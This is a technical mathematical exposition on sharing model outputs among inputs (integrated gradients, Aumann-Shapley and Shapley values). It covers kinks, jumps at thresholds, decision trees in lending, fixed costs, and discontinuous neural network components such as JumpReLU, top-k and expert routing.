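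Without this axiom, more than one kind of noise is possible. On piecewise-linear functions, normal noise with a standard deviation proportional to each input's change satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy, positivity, symmetry, rescaling invariance, proportionality and the difference-quotient version of symmetric monotonicity. But for $\max\big(\tfrac12(x_1+x_2),\,x_3,\,x_4\big)$, from all zeros to all ones, it gives attributions of about $(0.152,\,0.152,\,0.348,\,0.348)$, while the Mertens mechanism gives $(\tfrac16,\tfrac16,\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$. The usual machine-learning axioms therefore do not determine the attributions when three or more pieces meet along the path.

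Consistency is a natural requirement for sums of money or counts of the same thing, where the division into columns is a bookkeeping choice. It is less compelling for inputs that nobody would add together, such as age and debt, but it also rarely applies to them, because few models depend on them only through their sum. For images, even a change of resolution may not distinguish the two kinds of noise. If we replace every pixel with four copies and the network averages each block, normal noise shrinks by the same factor in every block and the blocks' attributions stay the same. The difference appears only when some pixels are split into more copies than others.

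Consistency also compares problems with different numbers of inputs, so the theorem does not apply to a rule designed for a single input format. It does not establish uniqueness for a fixed architecture either, because networks of a given size form a smaller class than all piecewise-linear functions, and the sum of two such networks may need a larger network.

### Networks that mix ReLUs with smooth layers

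Networks with softmax, sigmoid or similar layers are generally not piecewise linear, and neither of Haimanko's two classes contains all of them.

The theorem for the convex class extends to some mixed functions. One example is $x_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, in which one input scales the output of a ReLU. This function is not piecewise linear and has a kink along the diagonal. Adding $2x_1^2+2x_2^2$ makes it convex, with marginal costs that rise with scale. The original function is therefore a difference of two members of the convex class, so the theorem determines its attributions. At the point $(t,t)$, the gradients on the two sides of the kink are $(t,-t)$ and $(0,0)$. Averaging them and integrating over $t$ from 0 to 1 gives attributions of $(\tfrac14,-\tfrac14)$.

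This method fails for a kink such as the one in $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1-x_2^2-\tfrac12)$. As production scales up across this kink, the slope in $x_2$ drops. Subtracting another function from the convex class cannot produce such a drop. The diagonal crosses this kink only once, so integrated gradients is defined there, but a network can combine such kinks with others that contain the path.

The proof suggests a way to cover such networks. If a rule applies both to piecewise-linear functions and to mixed networks, the piecewise-linear functions determine the measure on the tube. The squeeze between continuous functions should then determine the attributions of any mixed network whose slopes converge as we approach almost every point of the path from almost every direction. No published proof appears to carry out this argument.

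### Use in attribution research

As of December 2026, no attribution paper appears to use Haimanko's theorem. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn survey nine economics and game theory papers from 1982 to 2014 that characterize the Aumann-Shapley method, but they do not include Haimanko's.

The closest work is *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which explains neural operators. These networks take whole functions as inputs, such as a temperature field, rather than lists of numbers. The paper treats the points of the field as a continuum of players, but relies on the smooth class pNA and the ordinary diagonal formula. In that class, the Shapley values on finer and finer grids converge to the Aumann-Shapley value, and the paper uses this fact to justify training an explainer at several resolutions. This convergence does not hold for every game with a kink on the diagonal, and the market with three kinds of glove is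 a counterexample.

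## How should a jump in the function be shared among the inputs?

At a kink, integrated gradients may have no unique answer. At a jump it has one, but part of the total is missing. Suppose the output along the straight line is smooth except at a few moments, where it jumps by $J_1,\dots,J_r$. The chain rule holds between the jumps, so

$$\sum_i IG_i(F)=F(x)-F(x')-(J_1+\dots+J_r).$$

Let $F$ be $x_1x_2$, plus 1 if $x_1+x_2\ge1$. From $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, $F$ rises by 2, but integrated gradients returns $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, which sums to only 1 because it omits the jump. A decision tree is constant between its jumps, so integrated gradients assigns zero to every input. Sampling more points on the path doesn't recover the jumps, because the gradient is already correct at every sampled point. To restore completeness, a rule has to divide each jump among the inputs.

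### One flat boundary

Suppose a lender approves an application if income plus half of savings is at least 60 (in thousands). An applicant has an income of 50 and savings of 40, and the baseline is zero for both. The output jumps from 0 to 1 as the inputs move from the baseline to the applicant's values.

Two cost-sharing axioms settle this case without any derivatives. Let $F(x)=g(w_1x_1+\dots+w_kx_k)$, where the weights are positive and $g$ is any function with $g(0)=0$. With consistency and rescaling invariance as Samet and colleagues state them, the argument takes three steps:

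1. Measure each input in new units, $u_i=w_ix_i$. The function now depends only on the total of the $u_i$, and the quantities are $w_ia_i$.
2. By consistency, all inputs have the same price per new unit.
3. By completeness, that price is $F(a)/(w\cdot a)$.

Multiplying the price by the quantity gives

$$A_i(F)=\frac{w_ia_i}{w\cdot a}\,F(a).$$

The applicant's income contributes 50 to the total and the savings contribute 20, so income receives $\tfrac57$ of the approval and savings $\tfrac27$. These shares don't depend on where the threshold is, as long as the path crosses it. Shapley-Shubik would give each input half, because neither is enough alone.

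Smoothing leads to the same formula. Replace a jump of size $J$ at $w\cdot x=c$ with a steep ramp that rises as $w\cdot x$ goes from $c$ to $c+\delta$. On the ramp, the slope in input $i$ is $Jw_i/\delta$. The path spends a time $\delta/(w\cdot\Delta x)$ there, so input $i$ receives

$$J\,\frac{w_i\,\Delta x_i}{w\cdot\Delta x},$$

whatever the width of the ramp. This derivation also works for negative weights and for any baseline.

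It does depend on a ramp whose contour lines run parallel to the boundary. Merrill, Ward and colleagues (2019), in *Generalized Integrated Gradients*, a paper from the lending-software company ZestFinance, warn that other approximations of the same jump lead to other attributions. For an explicit case, take the boundary $x_1+x_2=1$ and let the ramp rise from 0 to 1 as

$$\frac{x_1+x_2-1}{\delta}+k\,\sin\frac{x_1-x_2}{\delta}$$

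goes from 0 to 1. As $\delta$ shrinks, this function converges to the threshold function at every point off the boundary. On the diagonal, however, its slopes in the two inputs have the ratio $1+k$ to $1-k$, so the attributions are $\big(\tfrac{1+k}2,\tfrac{1-k}2\big)$ for every $\delta$. If $k$ is between $-1$ and 1, the approximation never falls as an input rises, so positivity does not exclude it. The reason to prefer the parallel ramp is that it agrees with consistency.

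### The same formula in the theory of games

As a nonatomic game, the lender's rule is a majority game in which income holds $\tfrac57$ of the votes. Aumann and Shapley proved that the value is unique on the class bv′NA. In the survey, Neyman defines this class as the sums, and limits of sums, of games $f(\mu(S))$, each with a single measure $\mu$. The function $f$ may jump, but its total rise and fall must be finite and it must be continuous at 0 and 1. Each term may have its own measure and thresholds, so the uniqueness result also covers a sum of several threshold functions with different positive weights, even if the path crosses all the boundaries at once.

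Aumann and Shapley left open whether the Shapley values of finite approximations converge to this value, even for the simplest games with one jump. *Singular Games Have Asymptotic Values* (Neyman, 1981) proved that they do. Suppose we cut the applicant's income and savings into many small blocks that arrive in random order. The block that takes the running total past the threshold gets the credit. Neyman shows that the chance that this block comes from a given group approaches that group's share of the total, which is $\tfrac57$ for income. This requires the threshold to lie many blocks away from either end, which is why continuity at 0 and 1 matters.

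### Weights of opposite sign

The shares can become very large when some weights are negative. Let $F$ be 1 if $x_1-0.9x_2\ge0.05$ and 0 otherwise, with a path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. The two inputs contribute 1 and $-0.9$ to the weighted sum, which totals only 0.1. Dividing each contribution by this total gives attributions of $10$ and $-9$, although the output rises by only 1.

They are also unstable. At $(1,\,1.05)$ the attributions are about $18.2$ and $-17.2$, but at $(1,\,1.06)$ both are zero because the path no longer reaches the boundary. With a zero baseline and a positive threshold $c$, the path crosses only if $w\cdot a\ge c$, so the attribution to input $i$ cannot exceed $|w_ia_i|/c$ times the jump. In this example, the limit for $x_1=1$ is 20. The risk of instability is greatest when the boundary is close to the baseline and the individual contributions are large.

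A continuous function can behave the same way. A small ReLU network can exactly compute a function $F$ that climbs from 0 to 1 as $x_1-0.9x_2$ goes from 0.04 to 0.05, and the attributions at $(1,1)$ are again $(10,-9)$. Shapley-Shubik gives $(1,0)$ because it uses only values of $F$, and its attributions can't exceed the range of those values.

The classical theory excludes such jumps. A path that alternately raises $x_1$ and $x_2$ by small amounts can cross this boundary any number of times without either input falling. The total rise and fall of $F$ is therefore unlimited, so $F$ is not the difference of two non-decreasing functions. The proofs for smooth and piecewise-linear models add a steep linear function to make the model non-decreasing, but no linear function is steep enough here. For mixed signs, the formula therefore depends on the choice of a parallel ramp and has no uniqueness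 theorem to justify it.

### Thresholds on single inputs

Decision trees avoid this problem because each comparison involves only one input. If the path crosses a threshold on income alone, the weight vector has a single non-zero entry, so income receives the whole jump.

Merrill and colleagues build a general method on this observation. It covers functions $f(x)=g(x,D(x))$, where $g$ is continuous and $D$ is constant on each box of an axis-aligned grid. These include single trees, random forests, boosted trees, and neural networks that take the outputs of trees among their inputs. Lenders use such combinations, and often convert the final score to a rank to approve a fixed percentage of applications. The method lists the times at which the path meets a threshold, integrates the gradient between them, and adds each jump to the attribution of the input that caused it.

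Suppose a tree gives an applicant 0 points if income is below 40. If income is at least 40, it gives 1 point when savings are below 10 and 3 points otherwise. The baseline is zero, the applicant's income is 60, and savings vary:

| Savings | Threshold crossed first | Attribution to income | Attribution to savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | income | 1 | 2 |
| 15 | both at once | 2 | 1 |
| 18 | savings | 3 | 0 |

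With savings of 12, the path crosses the income threshold two thirds of the way along, which adds 1 point, and later crosses the savings threshold, which adds 2 more. With savings of 18, the path crosses the savings threshold first, which adds nothing, and income is then credited with all 3 points when the path crosses its threshold. The score is 3 in every row, but an applicant with more savings gets less credit for them.

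In the middle row, the path goes through a corner where two thresholds meet. Four cells surround it. The score is 0 if the applicant has crossed neither threshold, 1 if only income has crossed, 0 if only savings have crossed, and 3 if both have. Merrill and colleagues treat the inputs as players and these cell values as the worths of coalitions, and share the jump by the Shapley value:

$$\text{income: }\tfrac12\big[(1-0)+(3-0)\big]=2,\qquad \text{savings: }\tfrac12\big[(0-0)+(3-1)\big]=1.$$

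When $k$ thresholds meet, there are $2^k$ cells. If $f(S)$ is the value in the cell where exactly the inputs in $S$ have crossed, input $i$ receives

$$\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(k-|S|-1)!}{k!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big].$$

A random shift of the path gives the same result. A tiny sideways shift makes the path miss the corner and cross the thresholds one at a time. Suppose the noise in each input is proportional to the distance that input travels, as in the Mertens mechanism, with independent draws from one continuous distribution. Then every order of crossing is equally likely, and the average over orders is the Shapley value. Here the two orders give $(1,2)$ and $(3,0)$, which average to $(2,1)$. The choice between Cauchy and normal noise doesn't matter here, though it does at a kink where three or more slanted pieces meet.

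### Do the axioms force the corner rule?

Merrill and colleagues start with completeness, linearity, dummy and symmetry, and add four axioms:

- *Strong symmetry*: if two functions differ only in that inputs $i$ and $j$ have swapped roles, the attribution to $i$ under one equals the attribution to $j$ under the other. The axiom applies only if the function is continuous along the path.
- *Insensitivity to remote change*: only the function's behaviour near the path matters.
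- *Insensitivity to constant variables*: an input that does not change receives zero.
- *Reflexivity*: exchanging the baseline and the input reverses the sign of every attribution.

Their Theorem 16 states that exactly one rule satisfies all of these for functions that jump only where a single input crosses a threshold. The calculations below show several gaps in the proof.

The symmetry axiom, as printed, omits the condition that the two inputs have equal values at the baseline and equal values at the end. Without this condition, the axioms contradict each other. For $x_1+x_2$ from $(0,0)$ to $(1,2)$, symmetry would require the shares $(\tfrac32,\tfrac32)$, while linearity, dummy and completeness require $(1,2)$. The condition has to be restored in both symmetry and strong symmetry.

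The corrected symmetry axiom no longer settles every corner. For a function that is 1 when both inputs have crossed their thresholds, the proof divides the jump equally, but the corrected axiom requires this only if both inputs move between the same end points. One counterexample is a rule for two inputs that takes a weighted average over the two orders of crossing. When both inputs rise, it puts input 1 first with probability $\Delta x_1/(\Delta x_1+\Delta x_2)$. On the way back, it reverses each order and keeps its probability. If the inputs move in opposite directions, it weights the orders equally. This rule satisfies the corrected axioms at corners inside the path, but from $(0,0)$ to $(1,2)$ it divides the jump into $(\tfrac23,\tfrac13)$.

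The smooth part is not unique either, because positivity is missing from the list. For two inputs, take integrated gradients, evaluate

$$(\Delta x_1)^2\,\Delta x_2\,\frac{\partial^3F}{\partial x_1^2\,\partial x_2}-\Delta x_1\,(\Delta x_2)^2\,\frac{\partial^3F}{\partial x_1\,\partial x_2^2}$$

at the midpoint of the path, add it to the first attribution and subtract it from the second. On smooth functions, the result satisfies all the corrected axioms and even rescaling invariance. For $x_1^2x_2$ from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, it turns $(\tfrac23,\tfrac13)$ into $(\tfrac83,-\tfrac53)$.

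The class in the theorem also contains every continuous function, including $\max(x_1,x_2)$, for which the integral in the formula may not exist.

The last problem arises at corners at the end of the path, where the construction divides the change in value equally among the inputs and gives the neighbouring cells half their usual weight. Suppose $F$ is the sum of two terms, one adding 1 if $x_1\ge1$ and the other adding 3 if $x_2\ge1$, and the path runs from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. The two terms separately give $(1,0)$ and $(0,3)$, but the end-point rule gives $(\tfrac32,\tfrac52)$ for their sum instead of $(1,3)$, so linearity fails. The remedy is to apply the Shapley value to points where some inputs have reached their final values and the others are just short of them.

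For piecewise-constant functions such as trees, the corner rule still follows from a corrected list of axioms, provided the path neither starts nor ends on a threshold. The argument needs rescaling invariance, including shifts and reflections, and the assumption that the function's values exactly on a threshold don't matter when the path passes through it.

Near the path, a piecewise-constant function equals a constant plus a sum of terms, each equal to $c$ if every input in a group $T$ has crossed its threshold and 0 otherwise, where the inputs in $T$ cross at the same moment. Insensitivity to remote change lets us replace the function with this sum. We then rescale the inputs in $T$ so that each runs from 0 to 1. Since they cross together, this makes their thresholds equal and the term symmetric in them. Symmetry, dummy and completeness then give each input in $T$ an equal share of $c$.

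In the tree with savings of 15, the score equals 1 if income has crossed its threshold, plus 2 if both income and savings have crossed theirs. The first term gives $(1,0)$ and the second gives $(1,1)$, for a total of $(2,1)$. Shapley-Shubik satisfies the other axioms but, unlike this rule, violates insensitivity to remote change, because it evaluates the tree far from the straight line.

### Slanted boundaries that meet on the path

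Merrill and colleagues say their proof does not extend to boundaries slanted relative to the axes. They suggest that a single smooth boundary poses no problem, since the credit can follow its normal, the direction perpendicular to it. That description matches the shares from the parallel ramp only if all inputs change by the same amount. For the boundary $x_1+x_2=1$ and a path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,2)$, the normal has equal components, while the ramp gives shares of $\tfrac13$ and $\tfrac23$.

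Two slanted boundaries can meet at a point on the path. Let $F$ be 1 if both $3x_1+x_2\ge2$ and $x_1+x_2\ge1$, and 0 otherwise. The straight path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ crosses both boundaries at $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. If we shift the path so that $x_1$ is slightly ahead, it crosses $x_1+x_2=1$ last, and the shares are $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. If $x_2$ is slightly ahead, it crosses $3x_1+x_2=2$ last, and the shares are $(\tfrac34,\tfrac14)$. The average of the two is $(\tfrac58,\tfrac38)$.

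The axioms give the same answer in this case, because the boundaries meet at the midpoint of the path. Let $G$ be 1 if at least one of the two conditions holds. Then $F+G$ is the sum of the two separate threshold functions, whose attributions are $(\tfrac34,\tfrac14)$ and $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. Reflecting every input about the midpoint exchanges the baseline and the input and turns $F$ into $1-G$, except on the boundaries. By rescaling invariance and reflexivity, $F$ and $G$ have equal attributions, so each gets half of the sum $(\tfrac54,\tfrac34)$.

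This argument fails if the boundaries meet elsewhere on the path or if more than two meet. For non-negative weights, the theorem in *Values of non-atomic vector measure games* still guarantees that a suitable rule exists, but not that it is unique. If there are three or more inputs and we average over shifted paths, the distribution of the shifts can affect the shares, as it does at kinks.

### Is the straight line the right path for a tree?

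Ward, Kamkar and Budzik, who had helped write the original paper a year earlier, returned to this question in *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (2020). They compared Generalized Integrated Gradients with interventional Shapley values. For a single baseline, interventional Shapley values are the same as Shapley-Shubik, so they average over $n!$ paths when there are $n$ inputs.

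The two methods agree on any function that is a sum of single-input terms and products of two inputs, so they differ only on more complicated interactions. A tree's "both thresholds crossed" rule is one of these, because it is not a product of the two inputs themselves.

Ward and colleagues favour the straight line because the other paths pass through unrealistic combinations of inputs, such as one applicant's income with another's debts, where the model has seen little training data. In experiments with varying amounts of missing data, they found that attributions from the $n!$ paths could be less consistent. They conclude that the straight line is the better choice unless another path is more meaningful, because it will almost always stay closer to the data.

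They also acknowledge an advantage of the other method that matters particularly for trees. Interventional Shapley values do not change if we replace an input with a nonlinear function of it, such as its square or logarithm, but straight-line attributions do. In the example with savings of 18, suppose the tree receives the square of income and compares it with $40^2=1600$. It makes the same decisions, but the square reaches 1,600 after $1600/3600\approx44\%$ of the path, before savings reach 10 at about 56%. The attributions change from $(3,0)$ to $(1,2)$, while Shapley-Shubik gives $(2,1)$ in both cases. A tree uses only the order of an input's values, but straight-line attributions also depend on the distances between those values, which change with the choice of scale.

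Ward and colleagues also list as an advantage that their method reproduces Shapley values for games that a decision tree represents. If every input is 0 or 1 and every split is at $\tfrac12$, a path from all zeros to all ones crosses every threshold at its midpoint, so the whole calculation takes place at one corner. But their printed tree algorithm does not handle corners. It follows the path down the tree, divides it at each split it crosses, and records the time, the input and the leaf value. To handle corners, as it must for yes-or-no inputs, it would have to follow both branches whenever two splits occur at the same time, and then deal with up to $2^k$ cells. Ward and colleagues suggest random sampling for these cells.

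In the original paper's experiments, Merrill and colleagues added a third feature to a standard two-feature data set and trained boosted trees on it. The feature received almost no credit when it was pure noise, some when it was half noise and half the correct answer, and all of it when it was the correct answer. The results show that the method detects which features a model relies on, but many methods would pass this test, and it does not check how the method divides jumps at corners.

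### A jump at the baseline

Economists call a jump at zero output a fixed cost. For example, a factory may cost 20 million before it produces anything. The cost-sharing theorems exclude fixed costs by requiring $f(0)=0$ and continuity, and this exclusion is necessary for the five axioms.

Suppose a firm pays a fixed cost if it makes any cars or vans, and has no other costs. Changing the units doesn't alter this cost function, so we can choose units that make the quantities of cars and vans equal. Symmetry and completeness then assign half the cost to each. If we count red cars and blue cars as separate goods, the same argument assigns a third of the cost to each of the three goods, so the total for cars is two thirds. But consistency requires that total to stay at one half.

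Games with a continuum of players have the same difficulty. If any coalition of positive size is worth 1, the first arrival earns everything, so the payoffs depend on how finely we divide each group. Neyman shows that a single-measure game of bounded variation with a jump at 0 can have an asymptotic value only if it has an equal jump in the opposite direction at 1. The first arrival's gain and the last arrival's loss then cancel on average.

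*Axiomatic Approach to the Allocation of a Fixed Cost Through Prices* (Mirman, Samet and Tauman, 1983) gives two ways to share a fixed cost. One applies the Aumann-Shapley prices to the long-run cost function, which generally has no fixed component because in the long run a firm can also choose the size of its factory. It then splits each price into a part that covers the short-run fixed cost and a part that covers the variable cost.

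When the fixed cost has to be divided directly, the axioms change slightly. Bogetoft, Hougaard and Smilgins (2016) give the revised form of additivity in *Applied Cost Allocation*. Let $C(0)$ be the fixed cost and $\tilde C=C-C(0)$ the variable cost. Whenever $\tilde C$ is a sum of components $G_1,\dots,G_m$, the fixed cost must split into non-negative parts, one for each component, so that the prices for $C$ are the sum of the prices for the components, each taken with its part of the fixed cost. A component with a higher cost at the quantities produced must get at least as large a part.

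If the components all have the same cost, they must therefore carry equal parts, which points towards a division in proportion to variable cost. The resulting rule is

$$A_i=A_i(\tilde C)\left(1+\frac{C(0)}{\tilde C(q)}\right),$$

where $q$ is the list of quantities and $A_i(\tilde C)$ is the Aumann-Shapley share of the variable cost. If cars have a variable cost of 30 million and vans 10 million, a fixed cost of 20 million raises every share by half, to 45 and 15 million. Painting some of the cars blue no longer changes what cars pay in total.

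The rule suits costs better than models. Suppose the continuous part of a model gives attributions of 3 and $-2$, and the output also jumps by 1 at the baseline. The continuous part rises by 1 and the output by 2, so the rule doubles both attributions, to 6 and $-4$. If the net change in the continuous part were zero, the rule would divide by zero. For a tree with splits at the baseline, the Shapley value over the neighbouring cells avoids this problem, but it does not satisfy consistency.

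### Jumps inside neural networks

Some network components produce jumps even though the rest of the network is continuous. One example is JumpReLU, an activation function that some sparse autoencoders use to set weak features to zero. It outputs $z$ if $z$ exceeds a threshold $\theta$ and 0 otherwise, so its output jumps by $\theta$ at the threshold.

Let $\theta=1$ and $z=x_1+x_2$, and consider the straight path from $(0,0)$ to $(1.5,\,0.5)$. The output is zero for the first half of the path, jumps to 1, and then rises to 2. Integrated gradients counts only the final rise and returns $(0.75,\,0.25)$. The formula for a flat boundary splits the jump into $(0.75,\,0.25)$ as well. Adding the two gives $(1.5,\,0.5)$, which sums to the full change in output of 2 and so restores completeness.

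In a deeper network, a unit's input $h(x)$ is usually a nonlinear function of the network's inputs, and later layers transform the jump. If $h$ is smooth where the path crosses the threshold, and no other boundary passes through that point, the parallel ramp gives input $i$

$$J\,\frac{\partial_i h\;\Delta x_i}{\nabla h\cdot\Delta x},$$

where $J$ is the jump in the network's final output. A program can locate the crossing by repeatedly halving an interval of the path, run the network just before and just after it to find $J$, and compute the gradient of $h$ there. The formula becomes unstable when the path meets the boundary at a shallow angle, because the denominator is then close to zero.

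Top-$k$ selection keeps the $k$ largest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero. Max pooling is continuous because it passes on only the largest value, which is the same whichever tied entry it comes from. Top-$k$ also preserves which unit each value came from, and different units usually have different effects on the output. If unit 1 replaces unit 2 when both activations equal $h$, and their output weights are $v_1$ and $v_2$, the output jumps by $(v_1-v_2)h$.

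The boundary is the set of points where $h_1(x)=h_2(x)$, so its weights come from the difference between the gradients of $h_1$ and $h_2$ and often have opposite signs. Setting $h_1=x_1$ and $h_2=0.9x_2+0.05$ gives the boundary from the example above, where at $(1,1)$ $x_1$ receives 10 times the jump and $x_2$ receives $-9$ times the jump.

Mixture-of-experts networks have similar boundaries. A router scores several subnetworks, called experts, and sends each input only to those with the highest scores. When two experts' scores cross and the router switches from one to the other, the output can jump by the difference between their contributions. These boundaries are generally slanted too, so Theorem 16 does not cover them.

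A zero baseline can put the jump at the start of the path. If a router takes the input directly and its scores are weighted sums without constants, every score is proportional to $t$ along the straight line. The ranking of the experts then stays the same after the start, so the path never crosses a routing boundary. At the start, all the scores are zero and all the routing boundaries meet. If the experts give different outputs for a zero input, the function can jump there, and dividing that jump is a fixed-cost problem.
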